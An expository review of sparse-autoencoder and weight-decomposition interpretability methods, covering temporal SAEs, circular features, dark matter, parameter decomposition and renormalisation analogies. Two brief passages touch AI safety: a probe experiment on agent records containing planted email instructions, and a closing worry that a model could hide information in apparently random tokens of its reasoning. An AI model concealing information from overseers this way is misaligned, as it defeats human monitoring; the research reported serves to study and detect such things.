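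In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested whether information persists across tokens in ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a latent activated, they measured how much of the increase in the model's activation along that latent's decoder vector remained at later tokens. The increase faded more slowly in natural documents than in texts assembled from sentences of different documents, so some of the persistence depends on the document's continuity. Adding the latents from earlier tokens also improved the reconstruction of later ones, but only when the tokens came from the same document. Ordinary SAEs therefore capture some persistent information but leave some of it out of their reconstructions.

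### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

The predictable code $z_{p,t}$ comes from an attention layer that combines earlier activations. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for what the predictable part leaves unexplained. On web text, the method had the same reconstruction error as a BatchTopK SAE.

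To see which part carries slow information, researchers split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into slow and fast waves with equal energy. They then compared each with the codes, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Some of this separation follows from the design, because any average over past tokens changes slowly. The same objection applies to two other results from Lubana and colleagues. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable code was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the code linked the subject and the verb as strongly as in the unambiguous "The sailors man the boat". They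 interpret this as a sign that the code reflects the correct parse, but a running average would also make neighbouring phrases similar in both sentences.

An intervention test is harder to explain this way. The researchers arranged familiar words, such as "apple" and "car", in an arbitrary graph and gave Gemma a random walk through it. Gemma learned from the walk alone which words could follow which, and the predictable code reproduced the shape of the graph. When the researchers moved this code to a different word's position, the next-word predictions changed as the graph required for four of nine words, while no other code allowed this for any word.

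The predictable code isn't sparse, so it doesn't provide a short list of features to label. The method also worked poorly at a late layer of Llama, where the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that no longer helps predict the next token.

### Latents with different timescales

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the code sparse. They reserve 20% of the latents for general features and train them with a nested loss, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An additional term encourages these latents to stay similar from one token to the next. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is their code at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term is

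$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

plus a mirror image with the two tokens exchanged. It is small when neighbouring tokens from one text have more similar codes than tokens from different texts. Without the comparison between texts, a code that never changed would be a perfect solution.

On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues also measured how abruptly latents change between tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother changes. The general latents scored 0.10 and the rest scored 0.15. All latents together scored 0.13, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, so the extra term mainly sorts latents into slow and fast groups.

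Probes on the temporal SAE identified subjects better than probes on other SAEs did, with little or no loss on part of speech. They were also better at identifying which question a token came from, but the training term rewards almost exactly that. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it, accuracy rose by 11 points on the source question and fell by 10 on part of speech. So the researcher's choice of how far back to compare partly determines which features the SAE learns.

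Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on labels. Across 30 features, the general latents gave a better trade-off than ordinary latents between changing the subject of the output and keeping it coherent. Strong interventions on ordinary latents often made the model repeat a single word.

Luo and colleagues object to deciding in advance which latents should be slow. In their persistent SAE, each latent $j$ learns its own persistence $\lambda_j$, and the decoder uses a running state instead of the current activation:

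$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's activation at token $t$. The effect of one activation halves in about 7 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, 69 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.99$, and 693 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.999$, the highest allowed value.

Most latents learned fast timescales, and a small minority learned slow ones. On texts that switched between exam subjects, a probe on the slowest latents identified the current subject almost as well as a probe on latents selected using subject labels. An ordinary SAE with a running average added afterwards did worse than the persistent SAE, so learning the features and timescales together seems to help.

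Reserving latents for slow features doesn't reliably make those latents slow. Luo and colleagues also trained their own temporal SAEs. On Gemma, they got the same smoothness scores as Bhalla and colleagues, but on Pythia the order of the two groups was reversed. The supposedly slow group scored 0.18 and the fast group 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17 respectively.

One experiment tested whether slow latents keep information that matters later. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B records of an AI agent that had come across malicious instructions, for example in an email, but had not carried out the attack. They trained a probe at the end of the email to detect the instructions, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. The probe worked well on fast latents at first but fell towards chance, while slow latents retained a clearer signal. Changing Gemma's activations along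 the slow latents' directions also changed its answer to whether an attack had occurred. Gemma was monitoring the agent from outside, so this doesn't show that the agent itself used such information.

### Averaging before encoding

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) return to simple averaging for long conversations. They train an SAE on the mean activation of each turn, so a long reply has the same number of active latents as a short one. Attribution graphs are also much smaller, because each latent needs one node per turn instead of one per token.

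In one example, a model wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for wrong answers to such puzzles. An ordinary SAE had latents for digits and arithmetic but none for the error. Der and colleagues chose their examples to show such contrasts, so the examples don't show how common the contrasts are.

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the average less accurately because it was never trained on averages. Its error was 0.355 of the signal's size, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 1.8, worse than reconstructing every activation as zero. A nested version, in which half of the latents are also trained to reconstruct the average, had errors of 0.116 and 0.167, close to the best specialised SAE in both cases.

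Averaging activations over a passage still preserves information about words or formatting that recur throughout it. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared two ways of training an SAE on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE reconstructed a chunk's average, while the other used that average to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processed the two chunks separately, so only information they had in common could help with the prediction.

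Of 1,000 randomly chosen latents in the reconstructing SAE, 34.8% responded to a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on tokens. A latent that rarely activates can't pass this test, so part of the gap may come from differences in how many latents each SAE uses.

The predicting SAE was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for a temporal SAE. The reconstructing SAE was best at detecting when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, the reconstructing SAE still found 66% of these cases, while the token-level SAEs found fewer than 5%. Predicting a neighbour therefore captures more of what a document is about, while reconstruction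 keeps more of what happens within one passage.

### When a feature is a circle

All these dictionaries still assume that a feature is a direction, present to varying degrees. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in a plane.

Suppose that day $k$ is the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big),$$

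with Monday as day 0. No single direction captures this arrangement. Along the horizontal axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62.

An SAE can reconstruct the seven points perfectly with seven latents, one per day. Each latent's vector has an inner product of 1 with its own day and at most 0.62 with any other, so with a threshold of 0.8, only one latent is active for each day. This is the best possible sparsity, and every latent has a clear label.

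But the list of latents leaves out the circle, so it doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that a network could compute "three days later" for every day by rotating the plane by the same angle. In terms of latents, that one rotation looks like seven separate facts, from "Monday leads to Thursday" to "Sunday leads to Wednesday". A researcher could recover the circle by comparing the decoder vectors, but would first have to know which seven latents belong together.

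The problem gets worse when the quantity is continuous, like the time of day or the position in a line of text. With eight evenly spaced latents around a circle and one active at a time, the squared error reaches 15% of the signal halfway between two latents. With 32 latents, it stays below 1%. A larger dictionary therefore divides the circle into shorter arcs. This resembles feature splitting, except that each new latent covers a shorter piece of the same curve rather than a special case of a general concept.

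Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an SAE has no more active latents than there are dimensions along which the activation can vary, it has to switch to a different set of latents between some neighbouring points to stay accurate. A small change in the network can then look like one feature replacing another.

Attribution has a similar problem. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, with one attention head supplying the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Tuesday and Sunday share a horizontal coordinate, so the vertical one is needed to tell them apart. An attribution graph would give each head partial credit for the "Tuesday" latent, without showing that together they locate a point on the circle.

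Different kinds of SAE miss concepts with different shapes. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU latent is active on everything on one side of a boundary, so it can't isolate the middle of a range. If "small", "medium" and "large" have the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, no single threshold separates "medium" from both of the others. A TopK SAE has more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, whether the concept needs one dimension or several. The researchers designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems and report that it finds concepts the others miss. They conclude that no SAE suits every kind of concept, which makes it risky to treat a missing latent as evidence that the network lacks the feature.

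### Which colour belongs to which shape?

Averaging over tokens helps detect topics but makes relations harder to find. "Red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" contain the same colours and shapes. If each word adds its own direction, the two texts have the same average, and the same latents are active somewhere in each.

Keeping the tokens separate helps here. If attention adds each colour to the noun that follows it, the activation at "square" contains "red" in one text and "blue" in the other. But if a later token collects all four features by simple addition, its activation is again the same for both texts.

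Adding interactions between latents doesn't solve this. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, extended an SAE for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B with terms for pairs of latents. If $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $v_i$ is a learned vector, the nonlinear part is

$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \odot v_j)\, f_i f_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. These terms can represent what happens when two features occur together, such as "surprise" with "birthday" or with "diagnosis". But if "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are equally active in both texts, all the products are the same too. No calculation on the latents can recover a difference that the latents don't contain.

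Claflin's results also give only modest support for such interactions. The added terms reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but ordinary linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction, and a larger SAE might have learned those. Changing one interaction feature affected formal and emotional words in a way that simple addition didn't explain ($p = 0.027$), but Claflin had picked this feature out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to formality and emotion.

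A network that has to keep the pairs apart in a single activation needs some other code. It could have a separate direction for each combination, but ten colours and ten shapes would require 100 directions. Alternatively, it could store each object through a different linear map:

$$x = A(\text{red} + \text{square}) + B(\text{blue} + \text{circle}).$$

Swapping the colours now changes $x$, as long as $A$ and $B$ act differently on colours. With two objects, the ten colours and ten shapes need only 40 directions, one for each feature under each map.

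An SAE trained on such activations could learn two latents for red, one for each map. A researcher might label both "red" and mistake them for duplicates or a case of feature splitting, even though the difference between them connects the colour to its shape. To test this, the researcher could replace "red" with "blue" under map $A$ only, and check whether the model changes the colour it gives for the square but not for the circle.

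## Can features found in activations explain how they are computed?

Seven latents can describe the days of the week perfectly, even if the network computes only with the two coordinates of a circle. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation runs this risk. In their terms, features of the activations give the shortest description of the activations at one layer, while features of the model make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Their argument has four steps:

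1. Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain statistical patterns from the data, including patterns the network never uses.
2. A dictionary trained on one layer fits those patterns, and its loss has no term for what later layers do with them.
3. Several dictionaries can describe the same activations well, and the sparsest one need not match the network's computation.
4. The dictionary may therefore contain units that the network doesn't compute with.

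For the first step, they imagine a network whose two input numbers always fall on a complicated curve, although the network treats them as independent. The curve appears in the activations but plays no part in the computation. Real models also provide some evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such metrics do not show whether a transformer has been trained. A random transformer has learned nothing, so any meaning in its latents must come from the data and the architecture.

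On the third step, a commenter on the post points out that sparsity can favour either composed or separate latents, depending on the data. Composed latents are sparser for a single red square, which needs one instead of two, but an input that contains three colours and three shapes in every combination needs nine composed latents or six separate ones. Later layers could use either kind of feature in both cases.

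### A network that squares numbers

One of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples is a layer of ten neurons that approximates $x^2$. A version with three neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its neurons compute ReLU($x$), ReLU($x-1$) and ReLU($x-2$), and its output is the first plus twice the second plus twice the third.

| $x$ | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
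| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output depends only on how far the activation extends along the direction (1, 2, 2). An SAE can reconstruct these activations perfectly with three latents, one along each row of the table. Only one latent is active per input, so no dictionary could be sparser, and the labels "$x$ is 1", "$x$ is 2" and "$x$ is 3" describe the latents exactly. But none of the latents points along (1, 2, 2). The closest has a cosine similarity of only 0.80 with it, and the first principal component has 0.89.

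You can read the right direction off the output weights, or off the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons, which is (1, 2, 2) for every input. Chughtai and Bushnaq admit that having only one output makes this too easy. In their harder version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, and the results go into a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. The functions have to share neurons, and perhaps only one direction per function matters. An SAE could find latents that look sensible on examples but interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

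### Do interventions or transcoders solve the problem?

Researchers can test a latent's role by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. This works for the unused curve, because moving along it would have no special effect. It works less well for the squaring network, where it shows that a latent matters but not that the network treats it as a unit. Removing the latent "$x$ is 2" when the input is 2 lowers the output from 4 to 0, just as it would if the network had a lookup table with one entry per number.

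Interventions can also mislead more directly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports that changing an activation along a subspace can have the intended effect on the output and still give a false picture of how the network works. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all real inputs, but changing it would affect the output. If a researcher copies the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from an input with the feature to one without it, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes only because of the second coordinate, which never carried the feature.

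Transcoders avoid part of the problem because they predict an MLP's output from its input and so skip the unused directions among its neurons. In the squaring network, all of a transcoder's latents would have to contribute along the one output direction, but it would still need separate latents for different ranges of $x$, so it would not represent squaring as a single unit. If an MLP only rotates a curve, a transcoder can still cut the curve into pieces before and after the rotation. Chughtai and Bushnaq think transcoders and crosscoders are a step in the right direction, but that the ordinary versions have similar problems to SAEs.

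Some readers replied that SAEs are useful even with the wrong units, because it is valuable to know that a model represents "red" and "square" at all. The authors answered that the same defence would apply to neurons, which describe the activations without any error. They think the whole task is to work out the model's own features from its later computation. Knowing that a concept is present may well be enough for monitoring a model, but the units matter more for explaining composition, because three latents that feed one output make a single step in the network look like three. The authors agree that their argument isn't decisive, and their hypothetical examples can't show how often real SAEs find the wrong units.

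### Dark matter

Even with the right units, a dictionary would explain only the part of the activation that it reconstructs. Researchers call the rest dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map $B$ to predict the SAE's error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + e.$$

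$Bx$ is the linear error, and the remainder $e$ is the nonlinear error. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, or about half according to the paper's summary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

As dictionaries grow, if the number of active latents stays the same, the linear error shrinks, but the nonlinear error in the middle layers remains roughly constant. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a large one leaves 20%. If 10 percentage points are nonlinear in both, the nonlinear share of the error rises from a third to a half. In some other layers the nonlinear error falls a little with dictionary size, and it also falls when more latents can be active. By extrapolation, Engels and colleagues expect some linear error to remain even in very large dictionaries.

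The linear error probably includes features that don't have a latent yet. If a missing feature has a direction perpendicular to the others, a linear map can pick it out of the activation. Two modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. An SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

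An SAE can produce nonlinear error even when the network's features are linear. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 stays off when its feature has a strength of 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.4, but it leaves no error at a strength of 0.8. To test whether a better encoder would reduce the error, Engels and colleagues searched for a better combination of latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. A weak encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error, although the search was limited to the same dictionary and number of latents.

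An SAE's reconstruction error can hide one of the inputs to a composition. Suppose a network computes a feature from two earlier ones, but the SAE reconstructs only one of them. An attribution graph will then connect the new feature to one latent and an error node, where the trace ends. A larger dictionary may recover the missing input if it is part of the linear error, but one with the same sparsity probably won't help if the input is part of the nonlinear error, at least in the middle layers.

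The error itself is also hard to trace back to earlier latents. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, and explained at most about 10% of it. When they added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored, so the nonlinear error is not irrelevant noise. Larger SAEs also make their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a circuit that is hard to trace on a particular prompt may remain hard to trace with a larger SAE.

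### Decomposing the weights

The weights determine every step of the computation, including the steps that involve dark matter. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) therefore decomposes the weights directly. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to it. The network should need as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be simple, meaning it has low rank and covers few layers. APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then runs the network with only the top $k$ components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

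This also suggests a new definition of a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular component. "Cat or car" would count as a feature only if the network had a component specific to that combination.

Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on settings such as $k$. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

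$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece responds to the input along $v_c$ and produces output along $u_c$. Small auxiliary networks predict the importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece on input $x$, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and minimizes, in simplified form,

$$\Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f_{\text{masked}}(x), f(x)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p,$$

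where $D$ measures the difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact. If its importance is 0, training may remove any fraction of it, so the output can stay the same only if that piece is unnecessary for that input.

### Why the pieces have to add up

The first term in this loss is meant to prevent feature splitting. To test this, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey took the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions and inserted an identity matrix, which passes both dimensions on unchanged. A transcoder could use five latents for this step, one per feature. Their method, SPD, found only two pieces, which add up to the identity matrix.

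Five pieces could add up to it as well. If $d_1, \dots, d_5$ are the five feature directions, each of length 1, then

$$I = 0.4 \sum_{k=1}^{5} d_k d_k^\top.$$

But when the input is $d_1$, the first piece produces only $0.4\,d_1$, and the other four have to produce the rest. Splitting the matrix by feature therefore increases the number of pieces needed on each input. A transcoder latent can produce all of $d_1$ on its own because the latents don't have to add up to the original weights.

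In the plain pentagon network, both methods recovered a component for each feature. APD's components were about 11% too small, while SPD's were within 1% of the right size. Another toy network computes 100 functions of the form $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Both methods found a component for each function in the weights leading into those neurons, even when the neurons were divided between two layers. SPD also did this when they were divided among three layers.

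The methods disagreed about the weights leading out of the neurons. APD divided them into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that seem to act together as a single component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe APD's answer was wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen. But they were unsure at first which answer was right, so even a toy network doesn't always have a known solution to compare with.

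### From toy networks to language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. In a toy model, they recovered the expected two-step induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In GPT-2 Small, they found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball.

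In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) went on to decompose a full but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, replaces random removal with removal chosen to do as much damage as possible. Suppose 100 pairs of supposedly unnecessary pieces contribute +1 and −1 to the same output, so that each pair cancels. Multiplying every piece by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the output by about 4, while removing only the negative pieces shifts it by 100.

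The researchers report a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders achieved under standard training, with comparable interpretability and less feature splitting. They also decomposed attention, which attribution graphs usually freeze. In layer 1, for example, a piece of the query weights that is active on some copula verbs (such as forms of "to be") interacts with a piece of the key weights to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The pieces often span several attention heads, so analyzing one head at a time could miss them. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

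*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) studies a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, but decomposes only one of its attention matrices in the main comparison. The method trains an SAE together with the pieces of the weight matrix, so that each latent switches one piece on or off. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations, so the training signal comes from that output and doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

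In a test on a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model saw five examples and tried to pick the one that came from a different piece. It succeeded 62% of the time for the new method and 20% for VPD, the rate expected from guessing. But the new method's loss doesn't require the pieces to add up to the weight matrix, so it lacks the protection against feature splitting that the identity matrix illustrates. When the researchers added VPD's extra terms, the effects were mixed or negative. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. The method works on larger models partly by relying on activations again, so its pieces may inherit the problems of the SAE that controls them.

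It does provide a simple way to connect pieces across layers. If piece $a$ contributes $e_a u_a$ to the residual stream and a later piece $b$ responds along $v_b$, their interaction score is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_b e_a]\; u_a^\top v_b.$$

The score is large if the directions match and both pieces are active on the same inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the score linked pieces that detect a repeated name to later pieces in a known circuit for choosing the other name in a sentence. As with attribution graphs, interventions have to confirm these links, and the researchers tested some of them.

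### Using weights to interpret latents

Weights can also clarify what the latents of an existing SAE do. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) analyzes latents without running the model on text. It compares each latent's encoder vector with the token embeddings to find tokens that activate the latent. It also compares the latent's decoder vector with the output layer's weights to find tokens the latent promotes, and with the next attention layer's weights to find how it affects where tokens attend.

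By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". The share depends on the thresholds they chose. These latents are most common in the first and last layers, while alignment with attention peaks in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, early latents mostly recognise input tokens and late ones mostly promote output tokens. Liu and Deng then removed latents during real runs. Latents identified as promoting a token affected its score more than matched controls did in 88–100% of pairs, and the results for attention were similarly clear.

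This is good evidence about a latent's direct effects, but the method takes the latents as given. In the squaring network, it would show that all three latents feed the same output, which hints that they belong together, but it wouldn't replace them with one unit. It also can't examine anything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

One can also build a network whose weights are easier to interpret from the start, as in work by Gao and colleagues that Cao, Pruinelli and Thai cite. If training forces most weights to zero, each neuron has only a few connections to trace. This restriction also limits what a network of a given size can compute, so matching an ordinary model is likely to take a larger network and more training. The circuits would also explain the new network, which might not work like the ordinary one.

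### Do components of weights have levels?

Requiring the components to add up to the layer's weights could prevent absorption as well as splitting. Suppose a layer needs the weights $A$ for every animal and the additional weights $D$ only for dogs, so its total weights are $A + D$. If absorption occurred as it does in an SAE, one component would be $A$, for other animals, and another would be $A + D$, for dogs, so that each input needed only one. But these add up to $2A + D$. The components $A$ and $D$ add up correctly, and both are necessary on dogs, as the components for a parent feature (animal) and its child (dog) should be.

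This works only if the layer uses different weights for the two levels. If it passes "animal" and "dog" on unchanged, as the identity matrix does, the decomposition won't separate them at that layer, even though a probe could read both. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm, not as representations of properties of the input, so a hierarchy of components need not match a hierarchy of concepts.

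The size of a step also depends partly on the method. SPD and VPD start with pieces of rank one, the smallest possible size, which must be clustered separately to form larger components. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method but rarely used it, because the individual pieces were usually interpretable. In the network that computes 100 functions, setting the penalty on importance too low produced several pieces for the same function, while setting it too high split the single output component into roughly one piece per function.

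APD's measure of simplicity also adds up the ranks of a component's matrices across layers, which can bias it towards treating a computation spread over several layers as more complex than the same computation in one layer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai instead fix the number of components in advance, as in an ordinary SAE. None of these training losses has an equivalent of the Matryoshka SAE's nested terms. Such terms would require small components to combine into larger ones that also work as units.

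## Can renormalisation supply a method that works across scales?

Renormalisation is a family of methods that physicists use to turn a description of many small parts into a description of fewer, larger ones that still predicts the right measurements. Researchers have set out what a version for neural networks should achieve and tested some possible ingredients, but they don't yet have the method.

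### Removing every other spin

A renormalisation step removes the finest detail from a description, then rewrites what remains in the same form, so that physicists can repeat the step. They track how the numbers in the description change from step to step, and call those that grow "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant".

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a model of a magnet. It consists of a row of spins $s_i$, each +1 or −1, and a configuration has a probability proportional to

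$$\exp\Big(K \sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big).$$

The coupling $K$ determines how often neighbouring spins agree. At $K = 1$, they agree 88% of the time, and their correlation is $\tanh K = 0.76$. The correlation between spins two places apart is the product of the correlations along the two links, $0.76^2 = 0.58$.

If we remove every other spin, those spins become neighbours. To describe them with the same formula, we need a new coupling $K'$ that gives the same correlation:

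$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K.$$

A coupling of 1 therefore falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After three steps, the remaining neighbours were originally eight places apart, and they hardly influence each other.

A weak external field that favours +1 grows instead. Each remaining spin takes over some of the field's effect on the spins removed, so a field of 0.01 grows to 0.020, then 0.037, then 0.059. The growth slows because the coupling that passes on this effect is fading, and the field levels off at about 0.074. Whether a quantity grows can therefore depend on the scale.

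### What a scale-aware method should provide

In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed a research programme for applying these ideas to interpretability, without claiming that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense. They distinguish implicit renormalisation, in which the network itself organises information by scale, from explicit renormalisation, in which a researcher's tool produces coarser or finer descriptions of a trained network. In a diffusion model, for example, the amount of noise provides an implicit scale.

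Both kinds have a cutoff, a limit on detail. The implicit cutoff is the finest structure the network has learned, given its data, architecture and training. The researcher sets the explicit cutoff, for instance by choosing the size of a dictionary. An explicit description can be coarser than the implicit cutoff, but a finer one would include distinctions that the network hasn't learned.

Relevance also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The style of quotation marks in a text may affect the next token but not the topic. The method therefore needs a chosen observable, such as performance on a task, and a limit on error. It should return a smaller set of features, rank them by their effect on the observable, and bound the effect of everything it discards.

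If $c$ is the coarse description, $f$ and $f'$ are two possible versions of the discarded detail, and $O$ is the observable, one can write the desired guarantee as

$$|O(c,f) - O(c,f')| \le \varepsilon.$$

Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales. The Ising chain has a version of it. Suppose we fix one spin at +1 or −1 and look at the average value of a spin 20 places away. At $K = 1$, the choice changes that average by less than 0.01, out of a maximum of 2, so we can ignore it. At $K = 3$, the choice changes the average by 1.8.

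Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version of the guarantee is achievable but would prefer a strict bound. The difference matters for rare failures. If a discarded feature causes a dangerous output on one input in a million, its average effect is tiny, but a strict bound would have to account for that output.

### Dictionary size as a resolution setting

A larger SAE may replace a general "scientist" latent with separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to a renormalisation flow in which things that looked identical become distinct at finer resolution. In this comparison, dictionary size sets the resolution.

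They don't think this is enough, because a network's natural scale is probably more complicated than any single setting. They think dictionary size influences what a tool finds but isn't the direction along which to remove detail. The results on feature splitting support this view, because the reliability of a general latent depended on the number of active latents as well as on dictionary size.

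In the Ising chain, a fixed rule derives each coarse description from the finer one. No such rule derives a small SAE from a large one, because researchers train each from scratch on the same activations. Matryoshka SAEs come closer, since their small dictionary is part of the large one, but they still have no rule that derives the general latents from the specific ones.

Greenspan and colleagues also argue that Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs both find coarse features before fine ones, which suggests that the order is a property of the network. The independent comparison on image models weakens this argument, because the matching-pursuit SAE showed almost no sign of a hierarchy there.

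### An exact mapping that proves less than it seems to

The idea that deep learning is a form of renormalisation is older than SAEs. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) studied restricted Boltzmann machines, in which a layer of hidden units learns the probability distribution of the visible data. Stacking these machines forms a deep network, in which the hidden units of one machine are the visible units of the next.

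They compared this with a scheme by the physicist Leo Kadanoff, which couples the original spins $v$ to a smaller set of new spins $h$ and then sums over the original ones. Let $H(v)$ be the energy function that describes the data and $E(v,h)$ the energy function of the machine. If the coupling function in Kadanoff's scheme is

$$T(v,h) = -E(v,h) + H(v),$$

both procedures give the hidden spins the same probability distribution.

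*Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020), a review, calls the paper very influential. But the equation holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show that training leads to renormalisation. It also doesn't require the hidden units to represent anything on a larger scale. Kadanoff's scheme is exact if

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1$$

for every $v$. Keeping every other spin of an Ising chain satisfies this condition, but so does keeping only the left half. The left half is just a shorter chain with the same coupling.

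According to Greenspan and colleagues, papers by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick and by Koch-Janusz and Ringel suggest that, without further assumptions, these machines don't always learn the large-scale features physicists look for. *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) describes Koch-Janusz and Ringel's result more favourably, as a strong link that is hard to use in practice.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel also developed a method with an explicit test of relevance. It compresses a small region into a summary that keeps as much information as possible about distant regions. A buffer between the small region and the distant ones excludes short-range correlations, so its width sets the scale. The SAE that predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk of text is trained for a similar purpose, but without a buffer.

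### What counts as nearby in a network?

Distance is obvious in a row of spins and fairly clear in a text or an image, but it is not clear among the neurons of an MLP layer, because reordering them along with their weights does not change what the network computes. A method that merges each neuron with the next one in the list would merge different pairs after such a reordering, and could give a different description of the same network.

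Even among tokens, distance may not limit influence. In the Ising chain at $K = 1$, a spin's influence falls by about a quarter with each step, but attention can copy information from a token thousands of positions back without that loss. Greenspan and colleagues cite a worry that a model could hide information in apparently random tokens of its written reasoning, where a coarse summary of the text would miss it.

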